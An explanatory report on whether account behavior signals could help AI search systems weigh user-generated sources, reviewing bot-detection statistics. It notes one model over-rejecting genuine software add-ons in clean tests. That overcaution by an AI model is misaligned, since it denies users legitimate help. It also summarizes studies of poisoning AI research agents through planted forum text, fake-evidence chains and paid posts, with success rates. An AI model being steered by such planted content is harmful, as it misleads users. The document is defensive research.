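# Using account behavior data to judge the sources that AI systems retrieve

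## What are account behavior signals, and where could an AI system use them?

Account behavior signals, formally called behavioral provenance metadata, are facts about how an online account acts rather than the content of any one post. Examples include the account's age, how many posts it makes in a day, and whether it regularly shares the same links as a hundred other accounts within the same minute. Researchers have used these signals since at least 2010 to look for bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software, and platforms use them against organized manipulation. Bots are not necessarily malicious or a source of false information. For example, an account that automatically posts earthquake readings is a bot.

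These signals may have a new use in AI systems that search the web. Much of what such systems find is user-generated content, meaning pages that members of the public can write to, such as forum threads, comments, social media posts and wikis. The system usually has no information about the person behind a post, but it still has to determine, if only by default, how much the post can influence its answer. This is the post's source weight. Should the account's behavior affect that weight?

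### Three families of signals

The simplest signals are an account's age and its past activity. A nine-year-old account with a long record of posts about gardening has far more history to examine than a three-day-old account that reviews a medicine. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) recounts that a short account life was among the first warning signs that bot researchers relied on.

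Other signals concern rate and pattern. *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter* (Takahashi, Yoshida and Yasuda, 2026) defines several of them exactly. It defines posting rate as the number of tweets divided by the account's age in days, so an account with 30,000 tweets after 200 days has a rate of 150 a day. Its follow ratio is (followers + 1) / (accounts followed + 1), where the added ones prevent division by zero. An account that follows 4,999 others and has 49 followers scores 50/5,000, or 0.01. Timing is also a signal. *RoGBot* (2025), a bot detection system, is based partly on the observation that bots may post an unusual volume in a short burst.

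Fixed rules based on such numbers, like "distrust anything above 100 posts a day", can become outdated. Takahashi and colleagues tested how well such cut-offs last, using data on 10 to 11 million Japanese-language Twitter users per quarter from 2020 to 2022. When they applied a cut-off from one quarter to a later one, the share of users above it drifted. Resetting the cut-off brought the share back to almost the same level, but for many features the set of users above it had changed.

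The remaining family of signals concerns relations between accounts. Accounts are coordinated when they act together more closely than chance would explain, whether honestly or deceptively. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) notes that participants may share links, amplify posts or act in sync while each has an ordinary profile. As a clear example, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 accounts on X that posted identical or nearly identical Chinese text, 495 million posts in all, between May 2024 and March 2026.

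The families overlap a little. For example, *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) describes a detection method that writes each account's actions as a string of letters, with one letter for a post, another for a retweet and another for a comment. The method then looks for long sequences that accounts have in common, so it uses both a pattern within each account and a relation between several accounts.

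### What the signals are not

Account behavior is different from content provenance, the record of how a file was made, though people often confuse the two. The best-known provenance standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history to a photo or video, showing which device or program made it and how it was later edited. That history stays with the file no matter who posts it, so a new bot account can share a genuine photograph with a complete C2PA record.

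Ratings of whole websites differ from account behavior signals. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an automated fact-checker that looks up each publisher in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service in which people rate the credibility of news outlets. A single rating makes sense for a newspaper, whose editors are responsible for everything in it, but less sense for Reddit, where it would cover millions of unrelated authors.

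Proof of identity establishes who holds an account, and proof of personhood establishes only that a distinct human does. Neither shows how the account is used, since someone with a verified passport can rent out an account to advertisers and an anonymous user can behave scrupulously for a decade. Research doesn't always separate identity from behavior. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, counts Twitter's verified badge as a behavioral feature and warns that the badge has meant less since X began selling it in late 2022.

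Another method is to analyze the text itself. *SafeSearch* (2025), a project that stages attacks on AI search agents, includes a filter that does this, a prompt that tells a model to remove a search result only if its content shows clear evidence of unreliability. Such a filter gives the same result whoever wrote the text. Researchers found the copied Chinese posts on X by comparing text, but the copying is still a signal of account behavior because it depends on so many accounts posting the same thing. A reader who saw only one of the posts couldn't discover that.

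### From question to answer

A language model that answers from the web first decides whether the question needs a search, and if so writes one or more queries. A search engine returns a list of pages for each query. A ranking step picks the pages or passages that enter the model's context, the text available to it as it writes. The model reads this retrieved content, sometimes searches again, then writes an answer and cites some of its sources.

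*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps through 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. For each prompt that triggered a search, ChatGPT averaged about 3 queries and 43 web addresses, and Claude about 2 and 17. The assistants differed even more in their exposure to user-generated content. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

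Account signals could enter this process at four points. The bluntest use is to exclude a post before the model reads it. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese search company Baidu that already does something close to this, withholding pages from the model if they fail a source check. The system grades government sites 3, company sites 2, verified individuals 1 and everyone else 0. Government and company pages pass on their category alone, unless the question calls for an official source. An individual's page passes only if its subject area fully matches the query and its author clears a profile check, which draws on credentials, publication history, audience, publishing frequency and "behavioral patterns".

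When Baidu replaced its older category grades with this scheme, the share of answers that passed automatic evaluation rose by 5.2 percentage points, and human judges preferred the new answers by a net 2.7 percent. Baidu added the topic match in the same upgrade, so it is impossible to tell how much of these gains came from the behavior data. The profile check also fails authors for "insufficient evidence of a reliable producer", so it treats newcomers who have no record the same way as spammers.

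A gentler option is to keep the post and rank it lower. *RAVE* (2025), a system that sorts checkable claims from uncheckable ones, has a formula that shows how this could work:

score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and credibility. With α at 0.5, a passage with relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.2 scores 0.55, below the 0.75 of a passage with relevance 0.7 and credibility 0.8. RAVE bases credibility on the website. A designer could use an account-level score instead, and a post from a suspicious account would then need to be much more relevant than other passages to rank as high.

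The system could also put the signal in the prompt beside the text, for the model to weigh. RAVE does this too with its site-level scores, and its prompt contains each passage with its relevance and credibility. A note on a forum post might read "account created four days ago, 212 posts since". This helps only if the model uses the note sensibly.

Finally, the system could warn the user, for instance with a line under the answer saying that two of its sources are week-old accounts. The system would leave the post's weight unchanged, and the reader would decide how much to discount it. But a warning tied to citations would miss the many pages that a system retrieves and doesn't cite. ChatGPT cited only 13 percent of the addresses it retrieved. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53 percent of the claims in answers had support in pages that the system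 had retrieved but not cited.

### Who holds the data

An AI system can use these signals only if they are available when it needs them, and usually they aren't. Search results tend to reach the model as snippets, which are short extracts with a few facts about the page. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function that developers can give to Claude, lists an address, title, content and "page age" for each result. The page age shows when the site was last updated, not how old anyone's account is. *Service APIs*, from the search company Brave, describes a similar feed built for AI models and recommended for Reddit discussions, among other things. The feed supplies extracts, title, host name and date, and the documentation lists no field for the author.

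The controls are just as coarse. Anthropic lets developers allow or block a domain or a path within one, and Brave lets them exclude all user-generated content. A developer worried about fake reviews on a forum can exclude the whole forum, but excluding only the accounts that wrote them would require information the feed doesn't contain.

Platforms log every action of every account, including much that outsiders never see, and some sell or lend part of this data. xAI's *X Search* gives the company's Grok models access to posts on X at $5 per thousand and to user profiles at $10 per thousand, and developers can name accounts to include or ignore. X also offers a connection that lets other companies' AI tools search posts and look up users. A profile lookup is enough to work out an account's age and posting rate, but coordination is harder to detect because it requires comparing many accounts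 at once.

Some websites publish a little of the data themselves. Google (2023) described markup, a machine-readable description inside a web page, that gives its search engine a creator's handle and follower count. The sample code in Google's *Profile page (ProfilePage) structured data* also includes the date the profile was created. Any search company that crawls the page could read the same markup and pass it to a model.

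Open networks give outsiders more access. On the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, accounts' posts and follows are public records, so outsiders can compute the signals without asking permission. They can also publish their conclusions as labels, which are signed, machine-readable notes that one party attaches to another's account or post. AT Protocol's *Labels* defines a shared "bot" label for automated accounts. For each label from a labeler, the service that publishes it, users can choose to hide the labeled content, see a warning or ignore the label. The remaining holders of account data are outside researchers. Their collections, like the Twitter sample that Takahashi and colleagues used, are large but usually cover only a past period, and an AI system needs current information about an account.

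### Four statistical terms

Claims about how well the signals work rely on a few easily confused measures. One of them, the false positive rate, is the share of legitimate accounts that a detector wrongly flags. Katyal trained a detector on account metadata alone and tested it on 730 Twitter accounts not used in training. It flagged 14 of the 416 humans, a false positive rate of 3.4 percent.

The base rate is the share of accounts in a population that are bots or manipulators. In Katyal's test, where 314 of the 730 accounts were bots, it was 43 percent. A hobby forum where 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots has a base rate of 5 percent.

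AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a detector gives a random bot a higher score than a random human. For example, if two bots score 0.9 and 0.4 and two humans score 0.5 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in three of the four bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Because AUC compares pairs, it doesn't depend on how common bots are.

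A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Katyal's detector flagged 277 of the 314 bots, or 88 percent, and 3.4 percent of the humans. A flag is therefore about 26 times as probable for a bot as for a human. Multiplying this ratio by the odds before the evidence gives the odds after it. On the hobby forum, a flag raises the odds that an account is a bot from 1 to 19 to 26 to 19, a probability of about 58 percent. In Katyal's sample, where bots were plentiful, 95 percent of flagged accounts were bots.

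### From behavior to falsehood

Even a correct flag shows only that software runs the account. Giving a post less weight because its author behaves oddly depends on three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Detectors try to infer automation from behavior, but Ferrara points out that genuine users sometimes behave like bots and bots like genuine users. The 14 humans in Katyal's test are examples. Inferring coordination is difficult for a similar reason. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can drift into similar behavior independently. For example, fans who all post during the same football match will look synchronized.

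Evidence that an account is automated is not enough to show that it is deceptive. An account is inauthentic if it misrepresents who runs it or how many people are behind its message, and an account openly labeled as a bot does neither. Coordination is not enough to show deception either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of activists who organize their posting and are who they say they are. According to the paper, researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in distinguishing authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination.

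Evidence that an account is deceptive doesn't show that its claims are false. For example, a company that runs fifty fake customer accounts may have them repeat the true price of its product. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the truth of claims and the authenticity of the actors as separate parts of information integrity.

Suppose that 58 percent of flagged accounts are bots, as on the hobby forum, that a third of those bots deceive, and that half of what the deceptive bots post is false (the last two figures are invented). Multiplying these figures, about one in ten posts from flagged accounts would be false posts from deceptive bots. Whether that justifies discounting a flagged post depends on how often accounts without a flag are wrong.

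## Why would an AI system look beyond the text of a post?

An AI system would have little need for account data if it could recognize manipulated posts by reading them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether text analysis can detect manipulation in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They planted short advertisements for invented products in the material that AI research agents read, then tried to detect them from the text.

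### How a few words reach a report

A deep-research agent answers one question by running many web searches and writing a long report with citations. The study tested three agents whose code is public, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topic clusters. The questions in each cluster are different wordings of much the same request, such as where to find the best brunch in Detroit or how to cancel Comcast's internet service. The study used topics where community advice was expected to matter and manipulation was expected to be profitable, so its figures don't describe web searches in general.

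User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 percent of the web addresses that the three agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. For commercial agents, only the citations were visible. User-generated pages received 12.1 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (3 of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research.

Agents often retrieved the same few pages for different versions of a question. A page's recurrence is the share of questions in a cluster for which an agent retrieves it. One YouTube video had a recurrence of 1 because OmniThink found it for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Someone who can add text to such a page can reach people without knowing how they will phrase their questions. Recurrence depended heavily on the topic, though. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about canceling Comcast and only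 one about weight-loss supplements.

For each agent and cluster, the authors took the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product. They altered the search results on their way to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the live web. They then counted three outcomes. Exposure means that the search returned the altered page to the agent, citation that the report cited the page, and mention that the report named the invented item. No report mentioned the item without exposure, so the rates fit together as follows:

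P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract describes 38 to 51 percent as a citation rate, but that range is the mention rate in runs where the agent received the altered page. Over all runs, the mention rate was 22 to 37 percent.

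The planted words still influenced the agents when much more genuine text surrounded them. A longer advertisement at the end of full Reddit threads made up less than 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, but 30 to 53 percent of exposed runs still led to a mention. The subject of the advertisement mattered more than the amount of surrounding text. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the altered page, but it never named an invented cryptocurrency. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a stronger model might have mentioned the planted names less often.

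### Checks on the text

A common defense against planted text is to measure its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. This works against attacks that use near-gibberish strings optimized by a program. Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of this kind on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 clean ones of similar length. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so it tended to score as less surprising, with AUCs between 0.615 and 0.675. A filter that removes surprising text would therefore discard genuine comments more often than planted ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, because even the best measure scores a planted snippet as more fluent than a clean one only about two times in three. A reversed filter would also penalize people who write well.

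The study also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports by comparing each poisoned report with the one that the same agent wrote for the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, while pairs of clean reports from the same cluster averaged 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it is, since many of the clean pairs answered differently worded questions. But a system in real use would have no clean version to compare with.

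They didn't test whether a capable language model could spot the planted snippets if asked. They only estimated how many more model calls the checks would take, which was 7 to 11 percent more for user-generated pages and 33 to 61 percent more for everything.

A happy customer and a paid marketer can write the same sentence about a restaurant. If both are equally likely to write it, its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it should not change anyone's estimate of the odds that it is an advertisement. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang similarly said that it is hard to tell from a comment's content whether it was planted or written by a real user.

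However, evidence from outside the text doesn't have to be about the account. One of the planted sentences recommended a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist, and checking a map or business register could have exposed it. The same check wouldn't help detect covert marketing for a real restaurant.

### Can a more skeptical model solve the problem?

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models current in spring 2026. They measured endorsement, which means that the agent recommends what the manipulator wants rather than merely citing the page. Each model answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of manipulated results, for a total of 308 cases. The manipulation succeeded in 0.0 percent of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.4 percent of those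 on Gemini 3 Flash. The average across all models was 13.4 percent. These figures assume that the manipulator has already got a page into the search results, so they are more comparable to Zhang and colleagues' rates given exposure than to their overall rates.

Hidden instructions to the model succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time on average. Fake evidence worked more often. A single page posing as an institution succeeded in 14.2 percent of cases, and three seemingly unrelated pages that agreed succeeded in 24.8 percent. The most effective method, at 37.2 percent, was a chain in which a fake review cited a fake authority and a forum post cited both. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 39 percent with one source, 55 percent with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. Whether three pages are independent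 depends on who made them, which may not be clear from their text.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score is the best evidence against the need for account data. Using only the search results, the model flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. But it was sometimes too suspicious. When asked about ten add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with unmanipulated search results, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases, although OpenClaw is genuine. It made no such mistake in 11 other clean cases about different software, so the problem may be narrow. GPT-5.4-mini, which the main attacks had fooled only 0.8 percent of the time, rejected nothing genuine in the OpenClaw test. But when fake add-ons were planted, it recommended all ten and supplied the command to install them.

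Prompting models to scrutinize sources and cross-check helped somewhat, lowering the success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax M2.7. Chen and colleagues argue that prompts can supplement but not replace checks on where evidence comes from and whether sources are independent. They didn't build or test such checks.

### Manipulation of live systems

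The experiments so far altered search results privately. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, instead published articles about an invented concept on nine sites that AI search tools often cite. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 tools they tested, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, had cited the articles. After a tool's first citation, 62.9 percent of answers cited one of the articles and 32.2 percent repeated a distinctive detail from them.

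An invented concept is an easy target because no other page discusses it. When the researchers wrote about a technology debate that was already widely covered, only 3 of the 10 tools cited them, and 3.5 percent of answers after the first citation repeated their details. Existing material seems to offer some protection, although the two topics differed in other ways.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied 56 data voids, search topics with little reliable material. They published one page for each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the answers. Only 26.8 percent of the planted material that the tools cited or used came with a warning, and asking in a skeptical tone made little difference.

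Companies already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fabricated research technique. The firm delivered 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and within an hour the Chinese assistant Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does.

The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in the spring of 2026. They said that companies were covertly posting there to influence chatbots, according to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. A moderator later gave 404 Media an example. A user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an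 app, then edited the post after a series of comments to add a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots to produce sequences of comments. If so, the clearest evidence was in how the accounts acted, because the question itself looked ordinary.

These reports show that moderators see attempts at manipulation, but they don't show how often chatbots repeat the marketing. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the risk by simulating an attack using 460 questions about supplements adapted from Reddit. An invented compound appeared in 10 percent of the agent's reports, and in 46.5 percent of those where the agent had received the planted text.

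Some people manipulate AI systems for fun or as a protest. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has attracted 46,000 followers since January. Its members post absurd falsehoods, and in June DuckDuckGo's search assistant repeated one of them, that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

It isn't clear that data about the group's accounts would have prevented this. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the assistant drew on Reddit, but also that a news site had run the joke as a real story. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page lists that article as a source the answer cited. A warning attached to the Reddit accounts wouldn't have applied to the news site's article. The accounts weren't necessarily deceptive either. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the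 group because it was "clearly satire".

### Should AI systems block all user-generated content?

The simplest response is to stop using user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running Co-STORM on all 176 questions with eight sites blocked, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent didn't search more to make up for the missing pages, and its citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9 per report. A language model scored the reports' quality from 1 to 5, and the average fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

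That is a very small loss, which seems to support blocking. But according to the paper, its metrics barely capture what community knowledge adds, because the scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes. The grader judged coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, but not accuracy, so the test can't show whether the reports lost good advice or bad.

Some commercial products work with very little of this material. OpenAI Deep Research rarely cites it, and Amani and colleagues found no Reddit or YouTube pages in the search results that Claude received. Blocking it is easiest to defend where bad advice is dangerous. Someone asking about a drug dose, for example, probably loses little if the answer leaves out anonymous anecdotes.

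The case against blocking is strongest for questions about experience, such as whether a vacuum cleaner lasts or what happens when a customer tries to cancel an internet contract. The manufacturer and the internet company have an incentive to give flattering answers, so other customers may be the best source available.

It is also hard to block every site where users can post. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of the ten sites that each tool cited most. Blocking all of those sites would remove most of the tools' most-cited sources, while blocking only the famous ones would leave manipulators many alternatives. Neither approach would stop people from creating their own websites. Guerra and colleagues planted standalone web pages rather than forum posts, so their method would still work if Reddit were blocked.

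### What account data could have added

None of the defenses tested in these studies used account signals. Liu and colleagues came closest, by examining the accounts that the marketing firm had used for its 13 posts. The accounts weren't new, so a rule against young accounts would have missed them, and people can get around such a rule by buying old accounts. But the visible histories of the firm's accounts showed posts about unrelated commercial subjects, and the new posts had appeared close together. The researchers suggest that account history, posting timing, near-duplicate posts and sudden changes of topic could help reveal such campaigns. They haven't tested this, and they note that the detection and false positive rates are unknown.

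Even a good detector would have little time to gather evidence about the accounts, since Doubao cited one of the purchased posts within an hour. Removing posts later doesn't immediately stop the citations. Liu and colleagues deleted their own test articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing deleted articles on day 15.

Account data would be weakest against the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated, because that attack needs only one comment. If a ten-year-old account that posts about food twice a week adds a sentence praising a restaurant, its age, posting rate and relations with other accounts would look the same whether or not the restaurant had paid for the sentence. Planting text on more pages might create a detectable pattern, but manipulators would gain only moderately from the extra pages. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages per cluster instead of one, the overall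 mention rate rose from 31 to 41 percent for Co-STORM, from 37 to 46 percent for STORM and from 22 to 33 percent for OmniThink.

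## How well do account age and posting rate identify automated accounts?

Detectors that use age, posting rate and other account data do very well in tests on collections of labeled accounts. They have done much worse when researchers checked by hand the accounts that a detector had flagged on a real platform. Much of this gap comes from how researchers choose the accounts they use to build and test detectors.

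### Building a detector

A developer starts with accounts that someone has labeled as bots or humans, often just by looking at them. The developer then turns each account into a list of numbers called features, such as its age, posting rate and friends-to-followers ratio ("friends" is Twitter's old term for the accounts someone follows). An account that follows 2,000 others and has 100 followers has a ratio of 20. Other features record whether the profile has a description, a location and a picture, and how much of the handle consists of digits.

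A program called a classifier looks for combinations of features that separate the labeled bots from the labeled humans. Many detectors use a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the account is more than 1,000 days old, and then classifies the account as a bot or a human. The account's score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot. The developer or user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags accounts that score above it. A higher threshold flags fewer humans but misses more bots.

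Account age became a common feature because of early spam research. *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* describes a study that used honeypots, decoy accounts that attract spammers. The malicious accounts tended to be young and to stay active only briefly before others replaced them.

The best-known detector is Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, which Indiana University launched in 2014. Anyone with a Twitter account could enter a handle and get a score. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a handbook chapter by Botometer's developers, describes how the tool changed. The early versions fed more than 1,000 features, including data about text and social connections, into a random forest and achieved AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94. Users often thought a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance that the account was a bot, but it meant only that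 70 percent of the forest's trees had classified it as one. Version 3 added an estimate of this probability, which assumed that 15 percent of all accounts were bots.

Version 4 of Botometer used separate classifiers for different kinds of bots, because the features that identify a spammer may not identify a fake follower. The developers also released BotometerLite, which uses only account metadata and is less accurate but much faster. Within Twitter's limits on data requests, it could check 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for the full version.

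Botometer stopped scoring new accounts in mid-2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data. According to Elmas's *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), it returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides past scores. An AI system therefore couldn't use it to check an account created this year.

### A detector with an AUC of 0.977

Katyal tested how well account data identifies bots without the text of posts. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,045 of them labeled as bots, and trained random forests on 24 account features, on 12 text features, and on both. The account features covered age and daily rates, following and followers, the completeness of the profile, the form of the handle and display name, and the ratio of posts to likes. In five rounds of testing, each on a different fifth of the accounts, the average AUC was 0.977 with account features,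 0.830 with text features and 0.981 with both. As noted earlier, the account-only detector wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of humans and missed 11.8 percent of bots.

The comparison puts text at some disadvantage because the text features came only from the account's description and a single post. They measured things like length and the number of links, hashtags and exclamation marks, but not what the words meant. A model that analyzed the meaning of hundreds of posts might do much better.

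Account age was the most important feature. Human accounts averaged 2,420 days old and bot accounts 1,429. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 1.55 for age. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Posting rate was a much weaker signal. Bots averaged 25.7 posts a day and humans 4.8, but Cohen's d was only 0.21 because the rates varied enormously within both groups. A few very active accounts can raise a group's average without helping to identify the rest. In the model that used all 36 features, posting rate ranked eleventh in importance.

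The bots were nearly four years old on average. These results don't match the popular image of a bot as a new account that posts all day. Age also wasn't essential for detecting bots, since the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.971 when Katyal removed the features based on age and daily rates.

### Were the humans in the test typical?

Reviewers labeled the accounts by examining their profiles. The detector uses many of the same profile details, so it may partly reproduce the reviewers' ideas of what a bot looks like. If reviewers tended to label sparse profiles as bots, a detector that flags sparse profiles will score well whether or not those accounts were automated.

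The humans were also unusually prominent, since nearly half had a verified badge and the data date from 2017–18, before anyone could buy one. Elmas's study can be used for comparison with ordinary accounts because it includes 19.4 million accounts drawn from a sample of public tweets between 2020 and 2023.

| | Humans in Katyal's data | Bots in Katyal's data | Accounts in Elmas's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
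| Verified | 46% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Typical number of followers | about 9,800 | about 175 | 154 |
| Typical age in days | 2,420 | 1,429 | 728 |

The comparison is rough because Katyal reports geometric means for follower counts and arithmetic means for ages, while Elmas reports medians from later years, and some accounts in Elmas's sample are surely bots. Even so, the ordinary accounts look more like Katyal's bots than Katyal's humans on all three measures. The detector may partly be separating well-known people from everyone else, so on a forum of ordinary people it could wrongly flag far more than 3.4 percent of them.

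Katyal tried the detector on 100 accounts from another collection, TwiBot-20, and 16 of them scored above 0.5. This sample had no labels, so we don't know how many of the 16 were bots. Katyal considered the highest-scoring accounts plausible because they had few followers, few posts and handles made of a first name and a long number. But Twitter generates handles like that automatically, and 8.8 percent of the active accounts that Elmas used for comparison had one.

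Katyal calculated each account's age as of January 1, 2018, so any cut-off the detector learned from those ages would need to be reset for use today. A bot created in 2014 would have been under four years old on that date, but about twelve now if it were still running.

Katyal also tested the detectors on bot posts altered to look more human. When a script removed excess links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the posts, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which replaced the text features with values taken from human accounts, it fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. None of the account detector's features depends on what a post contains, so its AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests. That result isn't evidence that it would withstand a real operator. Neither test used a language model to rewrite the posts.

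About half of the 24 account features describe the profile or the name, which an operator can also change. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* warns that language models can now produce humanlike account metadata as well as text. Such metadata might not hurt Katyal's detector much, because removing either the profile features or the name features lowered its AUC by only about 0.001. An account's history is harder to fabricate, although operators can buy old accounts.

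### How much is a flag worth?

Even if the detector's error rates were the same everywhere, a flag would mean less where bots are rarer, as on the hobby forum described earlier. Now imagine a platform with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots. The detector would flag 88 of the bots. It would also flag 3.4 percent of the 9,900 humans, or about 333 people, so only 21 percent of its flags would be right. In general:

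share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of accounts that are bots, c is the share of bots that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate.

A detector can have a low false positive rate and still produce unreliable flags if it catches few bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) checked 4,134 accounts with Botometer's version 3 every day for three months in 2019. Nearly half were members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament or openly labeled bots, all easy for a person to classify. The rest came from a collection of bots and humans that Botometer's developers had labeled by hand. Botometer's AUC was 0.85.

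They then weighted their data so that 15 percent of accounts were bots and applied a high threshold of 0.76 from a published study. Only 59 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.5 percent, lower than that of Katyal's detector. But Botometer was only about 8 times as likely to flag a bot as a human, compared with 26 times for Katyal's detector. The table applies both sets of error rates to populations with different shares of bots.

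| Share of accounts that are bots | Flags that are right, Katyal's detector | Flags that are right, Botometer version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 95% | 86% |
| 15% | 82% | 59% |
| 5% | 58% | 30% |
| 1% | 21% | 8% |

The top row describes Katyal's test data, and real platforms probably have fewer bots. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter put the share below 5 percent among users it could make money from.

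Small differences in accuracy matter a lot when bots are rare. Katyal describes the detectors with and without text features as statistically indistinguishable, but the difference was significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.008). Adding text features reduced the number of wrongly flagged humans from 14 to 9 and the number of missed bots from 37 to 32. On a platform with 1 percent bots, this change would raise the share of flagged accounts that are bots from 21 to 30 percent. All of these figures are uncertain because the detectors made so few errors. For the detector without text features, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2 to 5.6 percent.

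Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that finding the base rate of bots by running a detector on a forum and counting its flags is circular, because choosing a threshold involves an assumption about how common bots are. A different threshold would produce a different count. They add that the 15 percent figure built into Botometer came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

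A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count. If Katyal's detector flagged 10 percent of a forum's accounts, the estimated share of bots would be (10 − 3.4) / (88.2 − 3.4), or 7.8 percent. This correction works only if the detector's error rates are the same on that forum. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of humans there, it would flag 10 percent of the accounts even with no bots present.

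An account's classification can also change from day to day. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 27.2 percent of one group of openly labeled bots scored both above and below 0.76 during the three months, as did 7.4 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American ones. An AI system that relied on such a threshold might discount a post one day and trust the same unedited post the next.

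### What happened when researchers checked the flags

When Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on members of Congress in April 2018, it classified 47 percent of them as bots. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 percent. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans, which would have corrected the results for politicians but not for other people. In similar tests in 2019, Botometer classified 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots.

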